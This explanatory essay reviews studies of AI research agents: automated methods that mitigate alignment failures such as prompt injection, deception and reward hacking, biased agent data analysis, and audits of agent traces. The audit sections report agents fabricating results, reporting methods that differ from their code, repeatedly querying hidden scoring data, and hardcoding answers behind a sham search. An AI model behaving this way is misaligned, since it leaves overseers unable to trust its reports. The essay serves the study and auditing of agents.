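Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) guarded against this problem more thoroughly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their August study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data being processed). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. Training was limited to about 30 minutes per method, on a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

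The agents received scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

headroom closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75 per cent of the headroom. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the result for each failure. The best methods closed 82 per cent of the headroom for deception. The lowest figure was 26 per cent, for sycophancy, and the highest was 96 per cent, for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success.

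The agents had worked towards those scores, so the researchers also used a benchmark that the agents never saw. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Ten useless methods would all do that by luck about once in 1,024 times.

For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. That choice made the hidden benchmark a validation set too, so they tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. Petri rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. In three-turn conversations, the average score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The methods improved the scores for almost every failure and length of conversation. When the researchers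 applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gains on the hidden benchmark and in the audits largely persisted.

In a separate experiment, one team of agents received scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the headroom on that benchmark and 69 per cent on the study's usual hidden benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2 per cent and −12 per cent, where the negative figure means that the model got worse. Someone who had checked only the usual hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked generally.

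The methods also had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the test for this was lenient. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. At these sample sizes, the test rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. A method that truly lowered a score by 8 points would usually pass, so a pass is good evidence against a collapse but not against a moderate loss.

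### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, the agents closed 67 per cent of the headroom and the humans 10 per cent. On sycophancy, the figures were 26 and 12 per cent. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

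The comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards.

The formula for the luckiest method gives a rough estimate of this bias. On a benchmark with 200 examples and an untrained score of 0.5, an excess of 8.6 percentage points is about 17 per cent of the headroom. Averaging over four such benchmarks would halve that to about 9 per cent. Luck therefore cannot explain the agents' lead on jailbreaks, but it could explain much of their lead on sycophancy. A fairer comparison would let both sides revise their ideas equally often and then score each side's chosen method on a fresh test.

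### Which kinds of transfer the studies tested

The two studies mostly tested different kinds of transfer:

| What changed | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the same task | Tested, but with repeated scoring | Improved on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures |
| Form of the test | Not tested | Improved in almost all multi-turn audits |
| Task | 0.94 on mathematics, 0.47 on coding | Not tested |
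| Size of an open model | Not tested | Gains held at 1.8 to 4.7 times the size |
| Production model and training | No significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | Not tested |

The August results do not establish why the method failed on Sonnet 4. The transfer tests used models of up to 14 billion parameters and the same benchmarks and audits as before. The Sonnet 4 trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, and any of these could have caused the failure.

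The August study also ran a fresh search on a production-grade model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This suggests agents may not need to transfer a method from small models if searching on the large one is practical. But the agent received Petri scores throughout, so the audit that had been an independent test for the small models was now the target. The 65 per cent may therefore be too high for the same reasons as the 0.97.

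### Evidence about the method and about the search

A good score on hidden data is evidence that a method works on the target distribution, but it may be weak evidence for the agent's explanation of why the method works.

For example, the agents' best method against deception trained a model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. Before seeing any results, the agent wrote that these pairs would make the model respond to whether a statement was true instead of contradicting everything. The method also trained the model to keep giving its own honest answers under pressure, as did the best human idea against deception, which didn't use the pairs. Writing the explanation down first prevented the agent from fitting it to the result, but that training might still account for most of the improvement. Testing the agent's explanation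 would mean training another model without the pairs.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind for sycophancy by restricting what the agents could use. When the agents could only train the model on examples of good answers, they closed at most 6 per cent of the headroom using only public data, and 4.5 per cent using any examples they liked to create. They closed 18.7 per cent when they could also train the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4 per cent with no restrictions. These comparisons are much better evidence about what made the methods work, although each comes from one run per condition.

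By Maher's argument, a method's success is also evidence for whatever produced the method. Here that is the whole search, including the agents, the shared forum and the scoring. The April result is one success for such a search, however many experiments went into it. The August study ran ten searches on ten failures, and all ten produced a method that passed on hidden data. That is much stronger evidence that a similar search would succeed on an eleventh failure, at least with small models and several good benchmarks.

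The evidence about how to run the search is less clear. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different starting direction helped a lot, but they compared only one team with different directions and one without. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not, and the results were similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

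Higher benchmark scores also became less informative about audit results near the top of the rankings. Chen and colleagues audited four methods for each of two failures, using Petri scores, where lower is better. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The researchers suggest that the small models may have had little room left to improve, or that the benchmarks could not produce further gains. Luck among the top benchmark scores would have the same effect.

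## AI data analysts and estimates that have no outcome to check

In Anthropic's April study, a server held the correct labels and could score whatever the agents tried. Many questions in social science and medicine have no correct answers on hand to check against. If an AI agent estimates how much immigration changes public support for welfare, nobody knows the true figure, and no later outcome will reveal it.

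### Why no outcome settles the estimate

An estimate of immigration's effect on support for welfare compares a country's actual support in a given year with what it would have been that year if immigrants had made up one percentage point more of the population. A survey can measure only the actual support.

Analysts often set aside half their data and check whether an estimate holds up in that half. Suppose immigration has no effect on support for welfare, but richer countries have more immigrants and less support. An analyst who ignores wealth might find that support falls by 0.2 percentage points for each extra point of immigration. The half set aside will give about the same figure. The match shows that the estimate is stable, but not whether immigration or wealth causes the lower support.

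Splitting the data can fail to catch even chance patterns. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used an international survey with about 152,000 respondents but only about 107 combinations of country and survey year. Everyone surveyed in the same country and year has the same immigration figure. If an analyst splits the respondents at random, both halves contain the same countries with nearly the same averages, so an accidental pattern among countries appears in both. Reserving whole countries for the test would help catch accidental patterns, but not patterns produced by differences in wealth between countries.

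### Same data, different answers

When there is no outcome to check an estimate against, a lot depends on which of several defensible ways of analysing the data the analyst chooses. This freedom to choose is called analytic flexibility. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6 per cent a year. Both answers are correct, because the share price rose.

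Human analysts disagree too. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do and nine did not. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a project in which at least five people reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published studies. Within a set tolerance, 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study.

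Such studies need dozens of researchers and months of work. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an AI agent tried 100 analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues chose four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two short descriptions of a scientist, with opposing beliefs taken from the real debate. They gave each description to 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 160 agents. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

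Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. It could see its earlier results throughout, and at the end it chose one of its 100 models to report.

The agents' reports tended to agree with their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups' estimates of how much support for welfare changes with each extra point of immigration differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, and that difference must have come from the agents' choices.

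Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If an analyst runs 100 independent tests on data with no effect, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of a significant result in the direction the analyst wants, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

An agent's 100 models were far from independent, which lowers the chance. But after each round, the agent could see which kinds of model gave the results it expected.

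Miao and colleagues also compared the agents with people. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had stated their views on immigration policy before answering the immigration question. From these data, Miao and colleagues calculated a gap of 2.8 points between teams with opposing views and concluded that the agents had reproduced 72 per cent of it.

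The human gap is disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, and that the effect of ideology is not significant once they are restored. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking*, reply that there was no such error. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the 72 per cent figure is meaningless, but the finding about the agents would still hold because Miao and colleagues assigned the agents' beliefs and kept everything else the same.

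### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened over the rounds as the two groups explored different kinds of models. It widened again at the end, because agents tended to report a model that suited their assigned belief better than their average tenth-round model did. Both the exploration and the final choice of model contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

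The agents' notes show how exploration went wrong. Two agents ran almost the same simple regression and found that support for welfare was slightly lower where immigration was higher. The agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that other differences between countries were distorting the result, and planned to adjust for them. That suspicion was reasonable, since differences in wealth could distort the result. But an agent that looks for flaws mainly in results that contradict its views will end up with results that support them, even if every flaw it finds is real.

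The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative effects, while those that used recent migration flows gave positive ones much more often. Agents with pro-immigration views had about twice the odds of using flows. A gap remained even when Miao and colleagues told every agent which measure of immigration and which measure of support to use.

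### What the reviewers could see

A second AI model, GPT-5.4, reviewed all 160 reported analyses for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of them, or 86 per cent, and the gaps above come only from analyses that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis. In 31 cases, or 78 per cent, a majority of the three passed the analysis, though reviewers often disagreed.

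Reviewers had instructions not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share. This is a fair way to separate competent from incompetent work, but it also means an analysis could pass even if an unmeasured factor was distorting every estimate.

The reviewers also saw a summary of only one of the 100 models. In a summary, a model that an agent picked for its result can look the same as one it planned from the start, and reports from the two sides passed at similar rates. A pass is therefore good evidence that the analysis had no glaring error, but hardly any evidence about how the agent chose it.

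In the trading study, Gao and Xiao found that 42 per cent of agents changed their measure after other AI agents reviewed their work in writing, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. They then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Many agents switched methods, but in opposite directions. Of those using dollar volume, 87 per cent switched to share volume, while 68 per cent of those using share volume switched to dollar volume. The convergence that did occur was largely due to agents copying the examples.

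### Asking for a particular result

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested stronger instructions in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, using the red-card data, an American election survey and a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects the time programmers take. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree merely because they were answering different questions.

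Agents running on four models each received one of five sets of instructions. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected runs with serious faults, such as invented results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

| Instructions | Runs rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
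| The same, but maximise support by any means | 57% |

The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the last set of instructions than under the first, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming trial. Rejecting faulty runs reduced the influence of the instructions but did not remove it.

The trial's result is surprising because random assignment rules out confounding. But the analyst still has to decide how to handle recorded times of zero, which task characteristics to adjust for, and how to allow for differences between programmers. These choices leave a determined analyst enough ways to go wrong, though fewer than in an observational study. *Same Data, Different Results*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, reports that experimental findings held up better than observational ones across the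 100 reanalysed studies.

Telling agents only that the hypothesis was probably true or false made a modest difference. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) also found that an anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods without shifting their overall estimates or conclusions, on much the same immigration question that Miao and colleagues used. The results may differ because Miao and colleagues required each agent to fit 100 models and pick one, and reminded it of its perspective before every round. A belief seems to bias an agent's results most when the agent has many to choose from and is repeatedly reminded which ones to expect.

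Alizadeh and colleagues then told agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of its runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed.

### Multiverse analysis and the m-value

Researchers can respond to analytic flexibility with a multiverse analysis, in which they run all the defensible analyses and report the whole range of results. For example, three ways to define the outcome, four sets of control variables and two types of model give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 analyses.

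AI agents make it practical to run many alternative analyses across whole fields. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents run 62,409 analyses for 324 finance papers. For papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68 per cent of the alternative analyses found an effect in that direction, but only 25 per cent did so with a p-value below 0.10. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. In 16 per cent of these papers, a single choice could decide whether the claim held. Some of this fragility may come from the data, because the agents usually had to rebuild the data sets and could reproduce only 42 per cent of the original estimates. Among the claims they did reproduce, an average of 41 per cent of the analyses supported the claim.

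Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could reasonably have run. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the claim) and (share at or above it)

Suppose agents run 1,000 plausible analyses and 20 of those analyses give an effect at least as high as the published one. The m-value is 2 × 20/1,000 = 0.04. The doubling allows for results that are equally unusual in the other direction, as in a two-sided p-value. Unlike a p-value, which is based on how the results of one analysis would vary across new datasets, an m-value is based on how results vary across analyses of the same data.

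For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that had passed AI review. One human team had reported a highly statistically significant negative effect, more than 12 times its standard error. Its m-value was 0.03, so only about 1.5 per cent of the agents' analyses, or roughly 66, gave a result at least as negative. The middle 95 per cent of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's 95 per cent confidence interval, so a reader who saw only one analysis would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

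If the 897 human analyses had been random draws from the same collection, about 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about 20 per cent of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, which could also produce unusual results.

A result with a low m-value can still be correct. If 98 per cent of analyses ignore countries' wealth and 2 per cent adjust for it properly, the correct estimate could have an m-value of 0.04. For the same reason, the 71 per cent of the agents' analyses that estimated a negative effect of immigration are weak evidence that the effect is negative.

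### Analyses that no agent tried

The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents try. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 analyses, no agent tried another 200 plausible ones, and 100 of those give an effect at least as high as the published one. Including all 200 makes the m-value 2 × 120/1,200 = 0.20, and the published result no longer looks unusual.

None of the 150 agents in the trading study used a method of measuring change that 58 per cent of human teams had used in the study it was modelled on, though the wording of the task may have steered them away from it. Choices of method also differed between models. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one family of statistics, while every agent running on Claude Opus used another.

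Miao and colleagues rebuilt their collection with GPT-5.4, and the two versions agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a human result had an m-value below 0.05. This is good evidence that the m-values did not depend on one model's tendencies. It is weaker evidence that nothing important was missing, because two models given the same list of choices to vary can leave out the same things. The prompt listed seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables.

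*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) shows how much a fixed list can miss. The system it describes, also called ForkSCOPE, reads the code and written report of each analysis, extracts the decisions, and groups those that answer the same question. It was applied to 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 by agents from the study by Bertran and colleagues and 19 by human teams. It found 317 points at which analysts had a choice. Seventeen of these came up in at least a quarter of the analyses, with a real split in what the analysts chose.

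Bertran and colleagues had classified the agents' decisions with a codebook written for the purpose. ForkSCOPE found nearly all of the codebook's 11 main decision points, but 60 per cent of the most common decision points it found were not in the codebook. Between 7 and 9 per cent of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report.

When Balaji and colleagues repeated ForkSCOPE's final grouping on identical input, the number of decision points varied from about 281 to 317, although the common ones were stable. Because ForkSCOPE works only from existing analyses, it can find a choice that a list left out, but it will miss any method that no agent or person in the collection used.

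### Whether prediction can discipline the choices

For some choices, analysts can try whatever analyses they like and keep the one that best predicts withheld data. For example, support for welfare might rise steadily with age or level off after 50, and a model with the right shape will predict new respondents' answers better. Similarly, an accidental pattern in the shuffled immigration data would probably fail to predict attitudes in countries the agent had not seen. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose similar checks in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They make reasonable changes to the data and the analysis to screen whether an agent can tell a real signal from noise.

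The analysis that predicts better can also be the wrong one. Suppose each extra point of immigration raises unemployment by 0.5 points, each point of unemployment raises support for welfare by 0.4 points, and immigration affects support in no other way. Its overall effect on support is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. A model that includes both immigration and unemployment will predict support better than one with immigration alone, because unemployment also varies for other reasons. But the model with both will estimate immigration's effect as zero, because it holds unemployment fixed. A government that wants to know how more immigration would change support needs the overall effect of 0.2 points.

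Other choices do not change the predictions. Suppose an analyst estimates that support falls by 0.2 points for each point of immigration. If the analyst treats all 152,000 respondents as independent, the standard error might be 0.02, and the result is highly significant. If the analyst accounts for people in the same country sharing one immigration figure, the standard error might be 0.15, and the result is not significant. Both versions make the same prediction for every respondent, so they get the same score on any holdout of respondents. In the red-card analyses, the method of calculating standard errors was the choice most strongly associated with whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported. Estimates from many new sets of countries would show which standard error was closer to the truth, but there are too few countries to provide them.

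The reserved half of the survey also cannot show which interpretation of the number is right. One agent may call the 0.2-point fall an effect of immigration, and another may attribute it to the wealth of the countries that attract immigrants. If they use the same fitted model, their predictions are identical.

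## Which parts of an agent's method stay unchecked, and what can check them

A research agent makes many decisions before it reports a result, but a test on withheld outcomes scores only the final predictions. For each of nine components of a method, the table lists what a pass usually supports, an example of what a pass can miss, and a check that can detect it.

| Component | What a pass supports | A case that shows the gap | A check that reaches it |
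|---|---|---|---|
| Question and target | The method predicts the outcome used in the test | Inaccuracy in benefit claims stood in for fraud | Compare with an outcome the predictions should not track |
| Data handling | The records were good enough to predict similar records | Random halves of the immigration survey contained the same countries | Hold back whole countries |
| Metric | The method does well on that score, over that mix of cases | AI weather models with good average scores did badly on heat records | Score rare or costly cases separately |
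| Model choice | The chosen model works on cases like those in the test | Fifty image networks scored alike until the images were pixelated | Stress-test several trained copies |
| Number of attempts | Luck is an unlikely explanation, if there was only one attempt | Alignment agents could query the scoring server as often as they liked | Log every attempt and keep a second holdout |
| Explanation | Little, if a rival explanation predicts the same outcome | A timing measure worked because electrons produced more photons | Test where the explanations disagree |
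| Causal claim | Nothing by itself, if the test only observes | Asthma predicted survival because it led to intensive care | Run a randomised trial or find a natural experiment |
| Range of validity | The method works in the conditions tested | Newton's law led to Neptune but failed for Mercury | Test in a new regime |
| Fidelity of the report to the code | Nothing, if the test scores only predictions | Reports on the red-card data left out 7 to 9 per cent of the decisions in the code | Read the report against the code and logs |

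Better outcome tests can close several of these gaps. For example, researchers can run a prospective test with heat records scored separately, or one with patients from another hospital. No outcome test can check whether an agent's report describes its method accurately, because the predictions are the same whatever the agent writes about how it made them.

### How common the faults are

An audit of an agent's work starts from its trace, the full record of a run, including its reasoning text, commands, code, outputs and files. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 800 traces in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks, called AutoResearchEval. Each task description included what researchers had believed and what remained puzzling, but left out what the paper found. Eight agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,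 attempted every task. In 30 tasks the agent had a number to beat, such as the best published accuracy. The other 70 were open-ended, with no score to guide the agent.

The audit looked for 45 kinds of fault and found about 16 in an average run. These are some of them:

| Fault | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Noticed a serious flaw in its own work but did not fix it | 82.5% |
| Drew conclusions that its method did not support | 77.5% |
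| Reported a method that differed from its code | 72.1% |
| Relied on a circular test or a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Was right for the wrong reason | 43.8% |
| Made up results | 15.6% |

In one run, the agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a type of equation. Instead, it found the exact solution in the task's notes and submitted that without reading the training data. The submission had almost no error on the withheld cases.

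Stronger models made up fewer results but drew unsupported conclusions about as often. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 made up results in 3 of 100 runs and drew unsupported conclusions in 80. For agents running on Qwen3.7-Max, the counts were 36 and 77.

Rates like these can supply the prior odds in the likelihood-ratio rule. If the 72.1 per cent figure is taken at face value, a report has a 28 per cent chance of describing its code correctly. A test that scores only predictions has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for this component, so a pass leaves that chance at about 28 per cent.

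For other faults, it is harder to infer the rate among successful runs from the rate among all runs. An agent that draws conclusions its method does not support may also fail more often, which would make the fault rarer among passes. For this reason, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend counting a behaviour separately in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happens in runs that fail anyway, it has not inflated the score. Fei and colleagues give rates only for all runs together. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, looked at correct answers alone and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 per cent of them, but only in small models that were already old.

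Some runs in AutoResearchEval passed with serious faults. One agent, working on historical texts, reported that it had catalogued 44 passages as an independent check on its results, but nothing in its code did this. Another found the original paper's statistical method, praised it as easy to replicate, and then used a different measure. An automated grader gave both runs full marks.

### How far to trust the AI judge

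People could not read 800 traces closely, so Fei and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, do most of the auditing. The model could open the agent's files and run its code, and it had to cite evidence for each problem it reported, such as a line in a log. Three human experts labelled 50 of the traces for comparison.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

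The judge and the experts agreed on 92.1 per cent of labels, but they would have agreed on about two thirds by chance, because most runs lack most of the 45 faults. Kappa corrects for this: it is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. The kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.75. An AI model that read only the transcript, without the files, reached 0.53, while the experts reached 0.85 among themselves after five rounds of refining the definitions.

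The judge found 81 per cent of the faults the experts had found, and 85 per cent of the faults it reported were also on their list. It therefore reported about 95 per cent as many faults as the experts did (0.81/0.85), so it was not simply harsher than they were.

But the judge and the experts may both have been too harsh. The instructions told the judge to describe 25 to 40 separate problems in each run. A program normally rejected an audit with fewer than 28, and the next attempt had to list at least five more than the last. Even careful work would collect a long list of faults under those rules. The experts used the same rubric, so their agreement with the judge does not show whether the rubric is fair. No human researchers attempted the tasks, so it is also unclear how well ordinary published papers would do.

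The 82.5 per cent figure has another weakness. The prompt for the open-ended tasks included an instruction to finish by naming the weakest point in the argument, but no instruction to fix it. Some agents that left flaws in place were probably just following instructions. Others left flaws that any careful researcher would have fixed. One reported that its simple model forecast energy use 22.4 per cent better than a neural network. In its closing review, it wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but it kept the 22.4 per cent figure in the abstract.

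### What other audits found

The faults also appear in a much larger but older set of runs. Ríos-García and colleagues examined more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B across eight scientific fields. They labelled each step by its role, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief, and recorded which steps drew on which.

In 68 per cent of traces, the agent gathered some evidence that it did not use. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In only 26 per cent, the agent revised a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in 7 per cent it tested one hypothesis in several independent ways.

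Ignoring evidence did not always lead to failure. Agents did it most often, in 82 per cent of traces, in tasks that mainly required carrying out a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. With enough guidance, these were also among the tasks they did best. In tasks that required working out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contains, agents ignored evidence in 60 per cent of traces, and even the best agents succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time on the broadest versions. An agent can often skip a reading and still succeed if it follows a good procedure, but identifying an unknown substance depends on the readings.

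Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, also assigned the labels.

More recent audits still find mismatches between reports and code, though at very different rates. *Beyond the Text* (2026) checked 96 repositories of research by autonomous agents and found at least one inconsistency between claims and code in 28 of them, or 29 per cent. Ten had substantial differences between the method described and the method implemented, and seven had leaked data or labels. The rate in AutoResearchEval was much higher, at 72.1 per cent. The two audits covered different agents and tasks, and they also used different thresholds for counting a mismatch. A judge required to report a set number of mismatches will include smaller ones.

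*Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that nearly all evidence about unreliable agent reports comes from expert review or a single AI judge. It reports no known earlier study that compared such verdicts, claim by claim, with labels from people who had not seen the verdicts. The evidence is enough to show that these faults are common, but not whether a new agent's report has a 30 or a 70 per cent chance of misdescribing its code.

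### Reading logs and rerunning code

A log can show what an agent tried and discarded, which a final score does not. In AutoResearchEval, one agent's log recorded all 128 queries it made to the scoring service while choosing cut-offs for detecting network attacks. The agent kept the cut-offs that scored best on the supposedly hidden data.

Reading logs can also show that an agent deserved a better score. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on a test of airline customer service and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. On average, the models succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8 per cent of the full set of tasks, and on 40.0 per cent of the tasks that remained after the faulty ones were excluded.

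Omissions are much harder to find in a log. If an agent never considers a second hypothesis, there is no log entry to show it. Auditors also overlook things that an agent has removed. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which three AI auditors checked a coding agent's work. In its report, the agent had dropped a warning that it had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model, and all three auditors missed this.

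Checking an agent's method also requires that someone kept records of its work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, examines which systems make these records public and sets out which records are needed to audit each kind of failure, since most kinds cannot be audited from the final paper alone.

Rerunning the code catches reported numbers that the code does not produce and results that depend on a lucky random seed, but it misses errors that recur on every run. In eight of the repositories in *Beyond the Text*, the auditors could reproduce the reported numbers even though the code did not match its description in the paper.

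An agent in AutoResearchEval made a mistake of this sort while measuring the errors of a weather model. It divided by the number of latitudes in the data, 121, instead of the number of longitudes, 240. This made every error too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. A rerun would give the same wrong figures. A comparison between two weather models would still show which one is more accurate, because both models' errors would be too large by the same factor.

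Reading an agent's program and rerunning it work better together. Another agent had to search for the best version of a quantum error-correcting code. It submitted a program that contained a genuine search but returned a stored answer unless someone changed a setting. An auditor who reran the program would get the same answer, and one who skimmed it would find a real search method. To catch this, an auditor has to check which part of the program runs.

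### Changing one choice at a time

To find out whether a component matters, a researcher can change it and keep everything else the same. One agent in AutoResearchEval compared a simple tree-based model with a neural network at forecasting energy demand. The simple model's average error was 5.95 per cent and the network's was 48.79 per cent, so the agent concluded that neural networks were unnecessary. But it had given recent demand values only to the simple model, and the agent's own analysis showed that demand an hour earlier was the most useful input. Changing only the network's inputs to match the simple model's would have tested the conclusion much better.

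Changing one part of a method to see whether its predictions improve can mislead when errors offset each other, as they did in Le Verrier's orbit for Neptune. Someone who corrected only the orbit's shape would have got a worse prediction and gone back to the wrong shape.

Trying every combination avoids the problem, but the number of runs grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each need only ten single changes, but they have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. AI agents can often run that many, and researchers can then calculate an m-value, which has the limits already described.

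### Unaffected outcomes and planted effects

A researcher can sometimes test a method on a related question whose answer is already known. One way is to apply the method to an outcome that the supposed cause cannot have affected. If people who take a vitamin pill are healthier a year later than people who don't, the researcher can compare the two groups' health in the year before the pill takers started, when the pill could not have had any effect. If the pill takers were already healthier, something else, such as wealth, probably explains part of the later difference.

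Finding no earlier difference is weaker evidence that the pill works. People may start exercising at the same time as they start taking the pill, and the exercise would improve their later health without affecting their health in the earlier year.

The check must also be able to fail. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 calculated an energy difference of 2.0 kilocalories per mole between two mirror-image arrangements of molecules. In a comparison model that should show no difference, it found exactly zero. The agent had used identical sets of positions for both arrangements in that model, so the difference would have been zero even if the method were useless. It noticed this in its review but still kept the comparison as its main result, and it got full marks.

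Researchers can also plant an effect of known size and see whether the method recovers it. This can catch a method that misses real effects or reverses their sign, but it can fail to reveal a bias. The analyst who ignored countries' wealth, for example, found that support for welfare fell by 0.2 points for each point of immigration when the true effect was zero. If a colleague then adds 0.5 points of support to the data for each point of immigration, an ordinary linear regression will give an estimate of 0.3. The estimate has risen by exactly the planted 0.5, but it is still 0.2 too low.

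Simulating the whole data set, including each country's wealth, would expose the bias because the researcher would know the true effect. It would also expose a standard error that is too small, which a holdout of respondents cannot do. If the estimates vary with a standard error of 0.15 and the analyst reports 0.02, the analyst's 95 per cent intervals will contain the true effect in only about 21 of 100 simulated data sets. However, a simulation that leaves out an important feature of the world will not expose faults that involve that feature.

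Planted faults can also be used to test the auditors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) inserted faults into data so the researchers knew what an AI auditor should find. For scientific code, it relied on tests that scientists had written, which were a less reliable answer key. A separate expert review had found that some of those tests reject correct solutions, so an auditor that approved code that failed them may sometimes have been right.

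### New regimes and independent replication

Trying a method in a new regime shows how far it works, and can also test an explanation if rival explanations predict different results there. Eulig's regime-shift check tests an agent's stated mechanism this way. Some errors carry over to the new regime, though, just as distortion from wealth would carry over to a survey of new countries.

A failure in a new regime can also be hard to interpret. If a cancer-detecting network does badly at a second hospital, it may have relied on the first hospital's way of staining slides, or the second hospital's doctors may have labelled the slides differently. Changing only the stain on slides with trusted labels would help distinguish these explanations.

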